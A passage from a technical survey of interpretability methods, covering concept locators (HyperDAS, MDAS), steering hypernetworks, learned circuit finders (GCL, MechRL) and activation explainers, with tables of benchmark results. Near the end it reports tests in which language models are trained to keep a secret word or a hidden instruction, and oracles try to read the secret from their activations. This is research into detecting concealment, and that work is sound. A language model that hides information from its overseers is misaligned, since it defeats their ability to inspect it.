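A flexible second model can reach a low loss without locating anything. Sun and colleagues describe several ways this happened and what they did about each.

One shortcut is to check whether the description matches the question. Suppose the prompt is "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of" and the description specifies latitude. The answer should remain "Austria". If HyperDAS can read the activations on the whole prompt, it can detect that the prompt calls for a country and make no swap. It would then swap only when the two attributes match, which is enough to get the right answers even if the subspace contains everything Llama 3 has stored about the city.

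To prevent this, Sun and colleagues mask the base prompt from the first mention of the attribute onwards, so HyperDAS can neither read nor swap those tokens. In a model like Llama 3, the vector at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the vectors HyperDAS can still read contain no information about the question that follows. The masking is especially important because HyperDAS reads every layer of the target model, whereas Schlichtkrull and colleagues deliberately kept later layers, where the model forms its answer, out of their classifier's input.

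A second shortcut exploits the blending. With nothing to discourage it, HyperDAS copies the last token of the entity's name in one prompt onto most of the tokens in the other. This produces the right answers but no location. The remedy is a sparsity loss, which adds up the weights that each counterfactual token has across all the base tokens:

L_sparse = (1/C) Σ_c penalty(c), where penalty(c) = Σ_b G_b,c if that sum exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise

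C is the number of counterfactual tokens. If "Paris" has a weight of 0.9 on each of four base tokens, its penalty is 3.6, but if it has that weight on only one, the penalty is 0. The coefficient on this loss is 0 for the first half of training, then rises to 1.5 by the end.

Too strong a penalty also fails, because HyperDAS then gives each base token a blend of all the counterfactual vectors, which can keep every sum low. Sun and colleagues regard this as closer to steering the model than to interpreting it. They trained three versions on occupations, one with no sparsity loss, one with a suitable amount and one with too much. All three had a Disentangle score of about 94% when the swaps used blended vectors, so a good score with blended vectors is not evidence that HyperDAS has found a location.

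For this reason, the tests don't allow blending. HyperDAS keeps a pair of tokens only if the pair's weight is the highest in both its row and its column. If "Paris" is paired with "nna" at a weight of 0.7 and with the first piece of "Vienna" at 0.6, only "nna" receives the swap, and the first piece keeps its own vector. Several pairs can remain, as long as no two share a token. The trained system does badly under this one-to-one rule if it was trained with no sparsity loss or too much of it.

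### Scores on RAVEL

Besides cities, RAVEL covers Nobel laureates, occupations, physical objects and verbs. A method that never changes anything scores 0 on Cause and 100 on Iso. Its Disentangle score, the average of the two, is 50, so a score of 50 is no evidence that a method works. In Huang and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, swapping the entire vector scored about 40, and sparse autoencoders scored 47 to 49.

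The baseline for HyperDAS is multi-task DAS (MDAS), which Huang and colleagues introduced with the benchmark. MDAS adds prompts about the other attributes to DAS's training. On Llama 2, this raised DAS's score from 57 to 66 on new prompt templates and from 57 to 60 on new entities. MDAS always makes the swap at the last token of the entity's name.

Sun and colleagues trained one HyperDAS model for each kind of entity, and another for all five together. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the Cause and Iso scores were:

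| Entities | MDAS | HyperDAS, one model per domain | HyperDAS, one model for all domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 | 58.8 / 90.5 |
| Nobel laureates | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 | 47.6 / 92.0 |
| Occupations | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 | 75.7 / 82.1 |
| Physical objects | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 | 92.9 / 94.5 |
| Verbs | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 | 86.9 / 95.8 |
| Average Disentangle | 76.0 | 84.7 | 80.7 |

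The last figure is the one Sun and colleagues report, but the ten scores above it average 81.7.

HyperDAS led by nearly nine points when each domain had its own model, but about four fifths of that lead came from cities and verbs. For Nobel laureates and occupations, the Cause score did not improve, and HyperDAS led only because its swaps disturbed other attributes less. In those two domains, nearly half of the swaps still failed to change the intended attribute.

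HyperDAS's lead over MDAS may also have more than one source, because HyperDAS can choose its tokens and adjust the subspace to each pair of prompts, and MDAS can do neither. To see which parts of HyperDAS matter, Sun and colleagues removed some of them and tested the system on the city data, where the full version has a Disentangle score of 82.4. Without cross-attention to Llama 3's activations, it still scored 76.1, compared with 66.9 for MDAS, so most of the gain on cities doesn't depend on that access. (This version still compares token vectors from layer ℓ when it pairs tokens.) When each swap replaced whole vectors instead of a subspace, the system scored 0.8 on Cause and 97.4 on Iso, which means that the swaps hardly changed any answers.

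In these results, the single model for all domains comes closest to testing whether training on one concept helps with others. It averages 72 on Cause, the same as the separate models, but 91 on Iso, compared with their 97. It does better than they do on occupations, where Cause is 25 points higher and Iso 17 points lower, and worse on everything else. So sharing one model between unrelated kinds of entity mostly reduced precision somewhat.

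Sun and colleagues also trained a symmetric HyperDAS, which treats the two prompts alike by randomly flipping the order of the two vectors in each pair. They reason that if a concept has a location, reading its value and overwriting it should involve the same place. With one model per domain, the symmetric version averaged 76.9, hardly better than MDAS. With one model for all domains, it averaged 54.8, with an average Cause score of only 12, which is close to having no effect. The asymmetric system's higher scores thus depend on treating the two prompts differently, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each concept has one location.

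### No concept was new

An amortised search is meant to handle concepts it was not trained on, but HyperDAS has not been tested on such concepts. Its training and test data cover the same 20 attributes, such as a city's country and a verb's past tense. The test prompts are new, but most of the entities in them also appear in the training data, including all 928 Nobel laureates.

This is partly due to the benchmark. Huang and colleagues' two standard splits hold back either a quarter of the entities or a quarter of the prompt templates for the final test, but never an attribute. With so few attributes, HyperDAS might do well by treating each description as an arbitrary label. One ablation provides weak evidence against this. When Sun and colleagues replaced the transformer that reads the description with a table of learned vectors, the score on cities fell to 31. That is far worse than never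 making a swap, so the drop may be due more to the simpler system training badly than to the loss of the description's wording.

HyperDAS also leaves the researcher to search for the best layer, because it works at one layer at a time. Sun and colleagues report the best result from layers 10 to 15. For cities, they trained it at every second layer of Llama 3 and found that the score peaked around layer 15. A later paper, *VISTA* (2026), uses a hypernetwork to produce vectors that steer Llama 3 towards a user's values, but reports choosing the layer through a separate validation search.

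HyperDAS can find only linear subspaces, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge growing evidence that some concepts are not represented linearly. However, in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) keep their own method linear because they argue that a successful swap proves less when the map is nonlinear.

They also point out that HyperDAS automates the search across tokens but still depends on curated pairs of prompts, each with a known correct answer. HyperDAS trained on about 421,000 such examples. Muratore and Mathis's method doesn't need the correct answers. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher lists the possible answers and states a rule, for example that the swap should move the model's choice to the position it chose in the other prompt. The method uses the target model's own choices, even when they are wrong. On MIB's tasks, it did about as well as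 training on labelled pairs, given the same amount of data. It learns a separate subspace for each concept, so each search takes less work to prepare, but nothing is shared between searches.

Choosing tokens does not require a hypernetwork either. In the competition built on MIB, Arad and colleagues let entrants submit a script that picks the token positions for each example.

### Hypernetworks that steer

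Later hypernetworks have been tested on new concepts, but they steer the model rather than locate concepts in it. They predict a change to the activations, at positions the researcher fixes in advance, that makes a concept appear in the output. Such a change can work anywhere in the network that can influence the output, even if it doesn't follow a representation the model already uses.

*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) simplifies HyperDAS for this purpose by removing the score matrix and the subspace. Its hypernetwork reads a steering prompt, such as an instruction to write in C++ syntax, together with the target model's activations on a user's request. It outputs a single vector and adds it to the residual stream at layer 20, at every token. The training set has about 16,000 steering prompts, and the test uses 500 others. A language model grades each response from 0 to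 2 for following the request, for expressing the concept and for fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three.

On new steering prompts, HyperSteer scored 0.61 with the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-2 and 0.93 with the 9-billion one. ReFT-r1, the best earlier steering method in the comparison, scored 0.51 and 0.63, even though it trained a vector for each prompt it was tested on. The two methods were tested on different sets of 500 prompts, but asking the model in words gave similar scores on both sets, so neither set seems much harder. These results are good evidence that training on some concepts can help with others. However, all the prompts come from labels for features of sparse autoencoders, and some of the new ones may closely resemble ones in the training set.

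Two further results are relevant to HyperDAS. Scores on new prompts rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training prompts, which suggests that 20 attributes are far too few for a locator to generalize. Access to the target model's activations also raised scores. On the smaller model, the full system scored 0.61, compared with 0.37 for a version that received only the steering prompt and 0.48 for one that also received the text of the user's request.

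Prompting the model still did better on new prompts, scoring 0.76 and 1.09. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared 23 methods, including HyperSteer and another hypernetwork, FLAS, on the same two models. It also measured side effects, such as lost accuracy on mathematics problems or changes in what the model refuses to do. No method that alters activations made the model express the concept more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects overall. The comparison used 500 training concepts, far fewer than HyperSteer's full set, so a hypernetwork with more training might do better.

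HyperTransport applies the same approach to image generators. Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransport*, describe a concept such as "Van Gogh style" with a few sentences, and convert these into a vector with CLIP, a network that places texts and images in a shared space. A hypernetwork about a thousand times smaller than the image generator then predicts two numbers, w and b, for each activation a that it may change:

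a_new = (1 − λ)a + λ(wa + b)

The user sets the strength λ between 0 and 1. If a is 2, w is 0.5 and b is 3, full strength gives 4 and half strength gives 3.

The hypernetwork can be trained without matched pairs of steered and real images. For each neuron, the training procedure collects activations from steered images and from images that really show the concept, sorts both lists, and reduces the average gap between values at the same position. If the steered values are 1, 4 and 2 and the real ones are 3, 2 and 5, the sorted lists are 1, 2, 4 and 2, 3, 5, and the average gap is 1. Maiorca and colleagues note that a hypernetwork could in principle learn from arbitrary labels for concepts, but would not then generalize to new concepts. CLIP makes this generalization possible because it places a new concept near related ones from the training set.

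HyperTransport was trained on 610 concepts and tested on 167 others. The comparison is fair to the per-case methods, which were trained on each test concept individually. On one of the two image generators, HyperTransport scored 0.280 for showing the concept and 0.416 for keeping to the original prompt. LinEAS, a per-case method with the same training objective, scored 0.278 and 0.431. Another per-case method expressed the concepts more strongly, at 0.322, but kept less of the original image. Results on the second generator were similar, with almost no difference between HyperTransport and LinEAS.

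HyperTransport took about 64 GPU-hours to train, while fitting LinEAS separately to all 610 training concepts took about 170 GPU-hours, or roughly 17 minutes per concept. Once trained, HyperTransport handles a new concept in less than a third of a second. By the break-even formula T/(c − s), it uses less compute than LinEAS after about 230 concepts. It is the clearest case so far of a hypernetwork that works on unseen concepts and saves compute. But all the methods in the comparison change activations at the same places, which Maiorca and colleagues chose beforehand, so the savings come from predicting what change to make, not where to make it.

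## Models trained to predict circuits for new tasks

Two systems from 2026 predict a location, in the form of a circuit, for tasks that were not in their training. Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), by Tan and colleagues, learns from small networks whose circuits are known in advance. MechRL, by Khadka, learns without such examples, using trial and error to cut edges out of GPT-2 small. By contrast, HyperTransport does not predict locations, and Sun and colleagues did not test HyperDAS on new concepts.

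Neither could work unless circuits for different tasks had something in common. In *S^3martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) see such an overlap between two published GPT-2 circuits, one for indirect object identification and one for completing three-letter acronyms. Both circuits contain attention heads that pass on information about the previous token, and heads that promote the right name or letter in the output. But both tasks consist largely of copying something from earlier in the prompt, so the resemblance may not extend to very different tasks.

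### Networks with known circuits

To train GCL, Tan and colleagues need networks for which they know the right answer. They know of no established way to get a provably correct circuit for an ordinary transformer, so they use networks made from programs:

1. Someone writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do. A program might compute, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x.
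2. Tracr, a compiler, turns the program into the weights of a transformer. Each operation goes to a particular attention head or MLP, which gives the circuit.
3. Compiled weights look very unlike those of trained networks, so a new transformer learns to do the same computation with the same circuit. Its training relies on interchange interventions. Swapping a value inside the circuit must change the output as the program predicts, and swapping anything outside it must leave the output alone.

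*InterpBench* (2024) contains 86 networks with known circuits, nearly all of which come from such programs. Each network was trained until it passed both kinds of swap test every time on its validation data.

To add variety, Tan and colleagues put another 30 programs through the same procedure. For 21 of them, the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behaviour, and one other program did not compile in time. This left 8 new cases, each consisting of a network and its task. Of the original cases, 48 were near-copies, each with the same circuit as one of 8 others.

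A test of generalization is meaningless if the test cases are near-copies of the training cases. Tan and colleagues therefore compared all the cases in five ways, including whether two programs have the same structure and whether two circuits have the same shape, and kept matching cases together in either the training set or the test set. This left 25 cases for training and cross-validation (choosing a configuration by repeatedly holding back some of the training cases) and 16 for the final test. None of the 16 test cases match each other on these checks, but the 25 training cases fall into only seven groups, so GCL has in effect seven kinds of example to learn from. The graphs are also small. The largest has 262 edges in the training set and 1,520 in the test set, compared with roughly 32,000 in GPT-2 small.

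### From a computation graph to a score for each edge

GCL starts by running the target network on an original and a corrupted prompt, with a backward pass on the original. This gives every edge six vectors at each token position:

- the output of the component where the edge starts, on each of the two prompts
- the edge's message on each prompt, meaning what that output contributes to the input of the component where the edge ends
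- the gradient of a loss at the receiving component, and the same gradient mapped back to the sending component

An edge's EAP score is the gradient multiplied by the difference between the two messages. GCL therefore receives everything needed to compute EAP, an existing per-case method, and would have to learn something beyond that product to improve on it.

The version of GCL that cross-validation selected turns the vectors into a prediction as follows:

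1. Convert all vectors to a common length, since the target networks have different widths.
2. Build a second graph, called a line graph, with a node for every edge of the computation graph. Link two nodes if one edge leads into a component and the other leads out of it.
3. Pass messages. In each round, every node combines its own vector with a weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors, both upstream and downstream, and puts the result through a small learned transformation.
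4. Pool each node's vectors over all token positions and prompt pairs, and reduce the result to one score between 0 and 1, which estimates whether the edge belongs to the circuit.

Networks that work this way are called graph neural networks. All nodes share the same learned weights, so GCL can process a graph much larger than any in its training set. Training pushes the scores of true circuit edges towards 1 and all other scores towards 0. Errors on true edges count more because those edges are rare.

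### Why two edges into one component interact

Message passing makes the score of one edge depend on other edges. Tan and colleagues justify this by showing that the effect of overwriting one edge can depend on whether another edge still works. Suppose that two edges bring the same name to an attention head, which needs only one of them. Overwriting either edge alone changes nothing, so a method that tests each edge separately scores both at zero, even though overwriting both ruins the answer. ACDC does slightly better because it keeps the second edge after deleting the first, but its circuit is still missing one of the two.

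For two edges, the interaction is

I = δ₁₂ − δ₁ − δ₂

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes in the task measure L from overwriting each edge alone, and δ₁₂ is the change from overwriting both. When both edges feed the same input of one component, and the changes are small,

I ≈ Δm₁ᵀ Q Δm₂

Here Δm₁ and Δm₂ are the changes in the two messages, and Q is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the component's input, which describes how the slope of L changes as the input changes. If L were linear in that input, Q would be zero and the effects would add up.

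For example, let L = u², where u is the component's input, currently 3, and suppose overwriting either of two edges lowers u by 1. Overwriting one edge takes L from 9 to 4, a change of −5. Overwriting both takes L from 9 to 1, a change of −8. The separate effects add up to −10, so the interaction is 2. The formula gives the same answer, since the second derivative of u² is 2 and (−1) × 2 × (−1) = 2.

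EAP uses only first derivatives, so it omits this term. EAP-IG captures some of the curvature but spreads it over single-edge scores, which don't show which two edges interact. The approximation requires L to be smooth, but L isn't smooth at the kink of a function such as ReLU (a common MLP component that outputs zero for any negative input). For larger changes, Tan and colleagues derive an exact version that averages Q over every combination of partial swaps.

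GCL's line graph links each edge that enters a component to every edge that leaves it, but does not link the incoming edges to each other. After two rounds of message passing, the score of one incoming edge can still depend on the features of another, because both are linked to the same outgoing edges.

Interactions also distort measured effects in a real language model. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) examined GPT-2's name mover heads, which supply the answer in indirect object identification, and the backup heads that take over when the name movers are disabled. Scored alone, the name movers had an effect of only 0.14, because the backups compensated for their loss, while the backups had an effect of 0.74. When the researchers held later components at their original values to prevent this compensation, the effect rose to 1.16 for the name movers and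 fell to 0.60 for the backups.

This is good evidence against scoring components one at a time, but it isn't evidence for training across tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own method, JuntaLearner, draws sets of attention heads, swaps each set as a whole, and learns which heads belong to the sets with the largest effects. Like MAttr, it starts from scratch for each task. A per-case search can take interactions into account, so any advantage of GCL has to come from what it learns from other cases.

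### Results on the 16 held-out cases

Tan and colleagues' main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true edges included in the circuit against the share of false edges included, as the circuit grows from no edges to the whole graph. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

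GCL's median AUROC on the held-out cases was 0.946, and the middle half of the cases ranged from 0.841 to 0.980. Without message passing, GCL scored each edge from its own features alone, and the median fell to 0.926. This gap of 0.020 is modest, since each median varies by about 0.014 with the random seed. But message passing helped fairly consistently across designs, raising the held-out median in six of eight variants that use the line graph, lowering it in one and leaving it unchanged in the other.

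PGExplainer, a per-case method, did just as well, with a median of 0.950. It was originally a tool for explaining graph neural networks, and it trains a small network to score edges. Tan and colleagues adapted it to transformers by training a new scoring network for each case to preserve the target network's output. EAP-IG had the highest median of all the methods.

When true edges are rare, a method can have a high AUROC and still produce a poor circuit. In a graph with 100 edges, 5 of them in the circuit, a method might rank five false edges first and the five true ones immediately after. Each true edge ranks above 90 of the 95 false ones, so the AUROC is 0.947, but a circuit made from the top five edges contains no true edges. The held-out cases are about this sparse, with a median of 5.7% of edges in the true circuit.

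Tan and colleagues therefore also limited each method to circuits no larger than the true one. Precision is the share of the chosen edges that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct edges that the method chose. The table gives medians, along with the AUROC when the curve uses every possible cut-off instead of ten fixed circuit sizes. (Cross-validation chose a different version of GCL for that column.)

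| Method | Trained across cases | Precision | Recall | AUROC, all cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCL | Yes | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.945 |
| GCL without message passing | Yes | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.858 |
| PGExplainer | No | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.887 |
| EAP | No | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.960 |
| EAP-IG | No | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.975 |
| ACDC | No | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.979 |

Message passing clearly helps, but GCL did worse than EAP in all three columns, even though it was given 25 solved cases and the quantities that EAP's fixed formula uses. Its circuits also reproduced the target networks' behaviour less well, with an average CMD of 0.18, compared with 0.05 for EAP-IG and 0.04 for ACDC (lower is better). GCL is trained only to match the labels, and a circuit can preserve behaviour without containing the labelled edges.

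GCL's results show that a trained locator can rank edges far better than chance in networks and circuits unlike those it was trained on, including some several times larger. Tan and colleagues call the study preliminary and restrict their conclusions to semi-synthetic networks. One difference from ordinary transformers that matters for GCL is that these networks have no normalization layers (which rescale the residual stream before each component reads it), so a fixed matrix gives each edge's message exactly.

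### Learning to prune GPT-2 small

MechRL works on a network trained on ordinary text, so nobody can supply a complete set of correct edges. Khadka instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy (here a neural network) selects actions and learns from the resulting rewards. The policy starts with a large set of edges, removes some of them, and determines when to stop. The remaining edges are the circuit.

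For each behaviour, EAP-IG first ranks all of the roughly 32,000 edges in the graph, and a prefilter keeps the top 3,000 as candidates. Khadka chose 3,000 because it was the smallest number of candidates that together reached a faithfulness of 0.9 on every behaviour in the study.

At each step, the policy receives 16 numbers for every candidate edge, including its EAP-IG score and rank, the layers and types of the components it joins, and whether it feeds an attention head's query, key or value. The policy also receives a few features of each component, which edges are left, how faithful the remaining circuit is, and how much of the step budget has been used. Unlike GCL, MechRL receives no activations, so its only information about a new behaviour comes from the EAP-IG scores and the measured faithfulness.

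The policy can then stop, cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges in a single action, or cut every remaining edge going out of one component. Cuts are permanent, and an episode lasts at most 150 actions. When the policy cuts several edges, it picks them one by one and rescores the others after each pick, so it can avoid cutting two edges when losing both would matter but losing either one alone would not.

After each cut, one run of GPT-2 measures the new faithfulness f, and the reward is the change in

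Φ = (1 − k/3000) − 5 × max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left and τ is a target, set to the faithfulness of all 3,000 candidates. The first term rewards small circuits. The second is a penalty that applies only when f is below the target. Cutting 30 edges adds 0.01 to the first term. If the cut also takes f from the target to 0.01 below it, the penalty is 0.05 and the reward is −0.04. Below the target, a cut of 30 edges is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.002 in faithfulness.

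Khadka trained a single policy on twelve behaviours, made up of four wordings of each of three tasks. The tasks are indirect object identification, completing a range of years, and naming the next argument in a Python function's documentation.

### Seven behaviours absent from training

Khadka tested the policy on seven other behaviours. The first test was zero-shot, meaning that the policy's weights stayed frozen. It still involved search, because the policy measured faithfulness on the new behaviour after every cut and Khadka kept the most faithful of several attempts. In a second test, called a warm start, the policy trained for another 80 iterations on the new behaviour alone.

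| Behaviour | Example | Edges, zero-shot | Edges, warm start | Faithfulness, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronoun | "Dave is a really great friend, isn't" → "he" | 628 | 390 | 0.995 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The author near the cars" → "is" | 480 | 440 | 0.937 |
| Acronyms | "The Federal Reserve Board (FR" → "B" | 491 | 445 | 0.957 |
| Simple syllogism | B matches A, and A is true → "true" | 1,175 | 290 | 0.920 |
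| Opposite syllogism | B is the opposite of A, and A is true → "false" | 779 | 700 | 0.943 |
| Country and capital | "The capital of France is" → "Paris" | 753 | 650 | 0.892 |
| Multiple choice | Choosing the letter of an answer | 819 | 700 | 0.933 |

Zero-shot faithfulness was 0.997 on the pronoun task but only 0.83 to 0.87 on the two syllogism tasks, capitals and multiple choice. The warm start raised faithfulness on those four tasks and shrank every circuit, though usually not by much. The exception was the simple syllogism circuit, which lost three quarters of its edges while its faithfulness rose from 0.826 to 0.920.

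The pretrained policy's results could simply mean that 80 iterations are enough to learn any of these behaviours from scratch. To test this, Khadka trained a second policy on each behaviour from random initial weights, for 200 iterations instead of 80 and with everything else the same. On six of the seven behaviours, these policies produced circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times larger than the pretrained policy's, with similar or lower faithfulness. On the seventh, the circuit was no smaller and was less faithful. The two kinds of policy differ little in faithfulness because almost any large subset of the candidates reaches the target. They differ in how much they prune, and the pretrained policy returned circuits of a few hundred edges from its first iterations.

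This comparison is the best evidence that something carries over between tasks, but it gives little evidence of what that is. Khadka describes it as a general pruning skill. That skill might be simple, such as making large cuts among the low-ranked edges until faithfulness starts to fall. A policy that starts with random weights has to learn even that, but a researcher could write it as a rule in a few lines. Comparing MechRL with such a hand-written rule would show how much of the benefit requires training on other circuits.

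### Checks on the circuits

A policy rewarded for faithfulness might find circuits that score well for the wrong reasons, so Khadka ran three checks on the zero-shot circuits. The necessity check overwrote the circuit and kept the rest of GPT-2. Faithfulness fell to between −0.05 and 0.04, meaning the model no longer did the task. The specificity check replaced the circuit with the same number of random edges, and faithfulness was 0.00 for all seven behaviours. Finally, Khadka checked whether the circuits contained the components that earlier researchers had identified by hand for six of the behaviours. The circuits contained all of these components for four behaviours, 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement and 7 of 8 for acronyms.

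These checks rule out a worthless circuit, but they are fairly easy to pass. GPT-2 small has only 158 nodes, and even the smallest zero-shot circuit has 480 edges, or 960 endpoints, an average of about six per node. If a circuit counts as containing a head when it includes any one of the head's edges, a random selection of 480 edges would also contain most of the known components. The result would be much more informative if the share of known components recovered were compared with the share in a random circuit of the same size.

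Testing necessity has a different weakness, because overwriting several hundred important edges may damage GPT-2 in general, not just the behaviour in question. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure this by overwriting one task's circuit and subtracting the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the intended task. Khadka's specificity check compares circuits against random edges on the same behaviour, so it can't detect damage to other tasks.

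### How much the prefilter does

EAP-IG discards more than nine tenths of the graph before MechRL starts, and the remaining candidates are already highly faithful. To test whether the policy only follows EAP-IG's ranking, Khadka compared the policy's circuit for each of ten behaviours (the three training tasks and the seven new ones) with the same number of edges from the top of the ranking.

Between 30% and 50% of the edges the policy chose were outside the same number of top-ranked edges. If the policy had picked at random, the share would have been 63% to 85%. For example, if 600 edges were picked at random from 3,000, on average 80% of them would be outside the top 600.

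Those departures from the ranking mostly help. Each comparison is between two circuits of the same size that differ only where the policy chose low-ranked edges in place of high-ranked ones. The policy's circuit was at least as faithful on nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was subject-verb agreement, where the policy's circuit was more faithful only when the policy had a warm start. Deleting the low-ranked edges without replacing them also lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours, with the simple syllogism as the exception.

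The test shows that the policy does not merely copy the ranking, but it does not show what causes the improvement. The policy measured faithfulness after every cut and had several attempts, while the ranking was fixed before any circuit had been tested. An untrained search with the same feedback might have recovered the same edges. ACDC is such a search, and it finds smaller circuits than MechRL on most of these behaviours. The test also covers only the 3,000 candidates. The prefilter removes any edge that EAP-IG ranks too low, so the policy cannot keep it.

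That limit is why Khadka left out induction, one of the best-studied behaviours in language models. Induction means continuing a repeated pattern, so that after "A B" and a later "A" the model predicts "B". In GPT-2 small, the prefilter had to keep about 16,000 candidate edges, half of the graph, before they contained a faithful circuit. Khadka attributes this to the circuit being spread over many edges, but the number needed also depends on EAP-IG's ranking, which may place important edges too low. Either way, the good results on seven new behaviours apply to behaviours that the prefilter can capture in 3,000 edges.

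Khadka proposes to drop the prefilter by training another network to predict how a cut will affect faithfulness. The policy could then try cuts on the full graph without running GPT-2 each time.

### Other circuit finders that learn

Two other methods from 2026 learn to find circuits, but they learn from scratch for each task and model. JuntaLearner ranks attention heads in models up to Llama-3.1-8B. S^3martCirc learns whether each component is unimportant, passes information on or transforms it. Zheng and colleagues tested it on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

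Other researchers reuse work across models instead of tasks. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) learns to map the scores of a small model's components onto a larger model, which avoids computing attribution scores on the larger one. The mapping worked best from the 1-billion to the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and less well across larger gaps in size and on Qwen-2.5. In some settings, the resulting circuits were more faithful than those found by scoring the larger model's components directly. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) looks for circuits that two vision models share. These circuits consist of learned features, so they don't show which attention heads or MLPs are involved.

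## The case for asking for a description in words instead of a location

A locator can only find a concept that someone has already specified. HyperDAS needs a description of the concept, and GCL and MechRL need pairs of prompts that bring out the behaviour. When a model does something unexpected, the researcher may not know which concept to specify. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. A researcher would have to guess the cause before using a locator to investigate this behaviour.

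HyperDAS receives a concept, such as "the country of a city", and returns a token and a subspace. An activation explainer does the reverse. The researcher picks a layer and a token, and the explainer describes in words the vector that the target model computed there. Given the vector at "nna", for example, it might return "Austria". Because the researcher chooses the location, the answer doesn't show whether the country is also represented at other tokens or layers, or which directions within the vector represent it.

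### Asking the same question everywhere

An explainer can still help with a search if the researcher asks it the same question at every position. For a 20-token prompt in Llama 3, that means asking "Which country is this about?" at all 640 positions and marking those where the answer is right. Each question takes one short run of the trained explainer instead of a DAS training run. The researcher could then run DAS on only the marked positions.

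The resulting map would show where the explainer can read the country. This is the same kind of evidence a probe gives, so an interchange intervention would still have to confirm the map. The worry about powerful probes is even stronger here, because the explainer is a language model and could infer Austria from a representation of Vienna alone.

Most explainers also accept activations from only a few layers, but researchers already use them to search across tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, ran an explainer along five transcripts in which Opus 4.6 had switched language, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the reply began, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian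 case, they did so even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. The researchers suspected, and later found, faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Knowing roughly when the information appeared was enough to raise this suspicion, without identifying a subspace.

### Activation Oracles

The most direct design trains a copy of the target model to accept activations alongside ordinary text. Earlier work, under the name LatentQA, had trained such copies for narrow jobs, such as answering questions about a chatbot's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation). Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted one that could handle any question. Their oracle works as follows:

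1. Run the target model on a text, such as a film review, and save the vectors at some of its tokens.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that gives the layer number, a placeholder for each saved vector, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. Run the oracle on this prompt. After its second layer, add each saved vector v to the oracle's own vector h at the matching placeholder, rescaled to the same length: h_new = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖.
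4. Let the oracle finish its run and answer in words.

The bars stand for a vector's length. If h has length 10 and v has length 40, the oracle adds a quarter of v.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about system prompts, and others are yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets. In the third kind, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the text that produced the activations. This task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, the oracle did best when trained on the full mixture.

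In the third task, an oracle that has learned to recover the surrounding text could recover a few words of the film review and judge the sentiment itself, so its answer would reveal little about what the target model had computed. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested the oracle on models with secrets. For a game called Taboo, they used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, each trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the data used for that training. The oracle had never trained on activations from such altered models, yet it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals.

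In another test, the target model receives a hidden instruction and follows it without revealing it. The oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. This is weaker evidence against the objection, because the instruction is in the prompt, written in a standard encoding called base64, and an oracle that recovered the encoded text could decode it. Methods that only read the target model's output also did well. The best of them has the model complete a user's message that begins "The secret is", and the oracle equalled or beat it on two of the three secret-keeping tasks.

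The oracle still misses the Taboo word about four times out of five. When it does, the researcher can't tell whether the activations lacked the word or the oracle failed to report it. The oracle also did better on Taboo when given the vector from a single token than when given vectors from the whole prompt. Someone using an oracle to search for a concept would therefore have to treat a "no" at any position with caution.

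Wrong answers are also hard to spot. One oracle trained by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a confident-sounding but wrong answer when asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, explaining that users had chosen a brand name to be memorable. Simple rewordings of a question also moved their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction, more than the seven-point lead in the hidden-instruction test. The researchers think their training data, a single narrow set of questions, probably made both problems worse, so these figures may not apply to an oracle trained on a broader mixture.

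### Predictive Concept Decoders

An oracle's answer gives no indication of what it was based on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, address this by placing a short list of concepts between the activations and the model that answers. An encoder reads the activation a at each token and has a dictionary of 32,768 directions, one per concept. It measures how strongly each concept is present, keeps the 16 strongest, and turns them back into a vector:

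a_new = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b)

The matrix W_enc and the numbers b produce the scores, TopK sets all but the 16 largest to zero, and W_emb converts the result into a vector for the decoder. For example, if five concepts had scores of 0.2, 3.1, −1.0, 1.4 and 0.9, an encoder that kept two would pass on 3.1 and 1.4.

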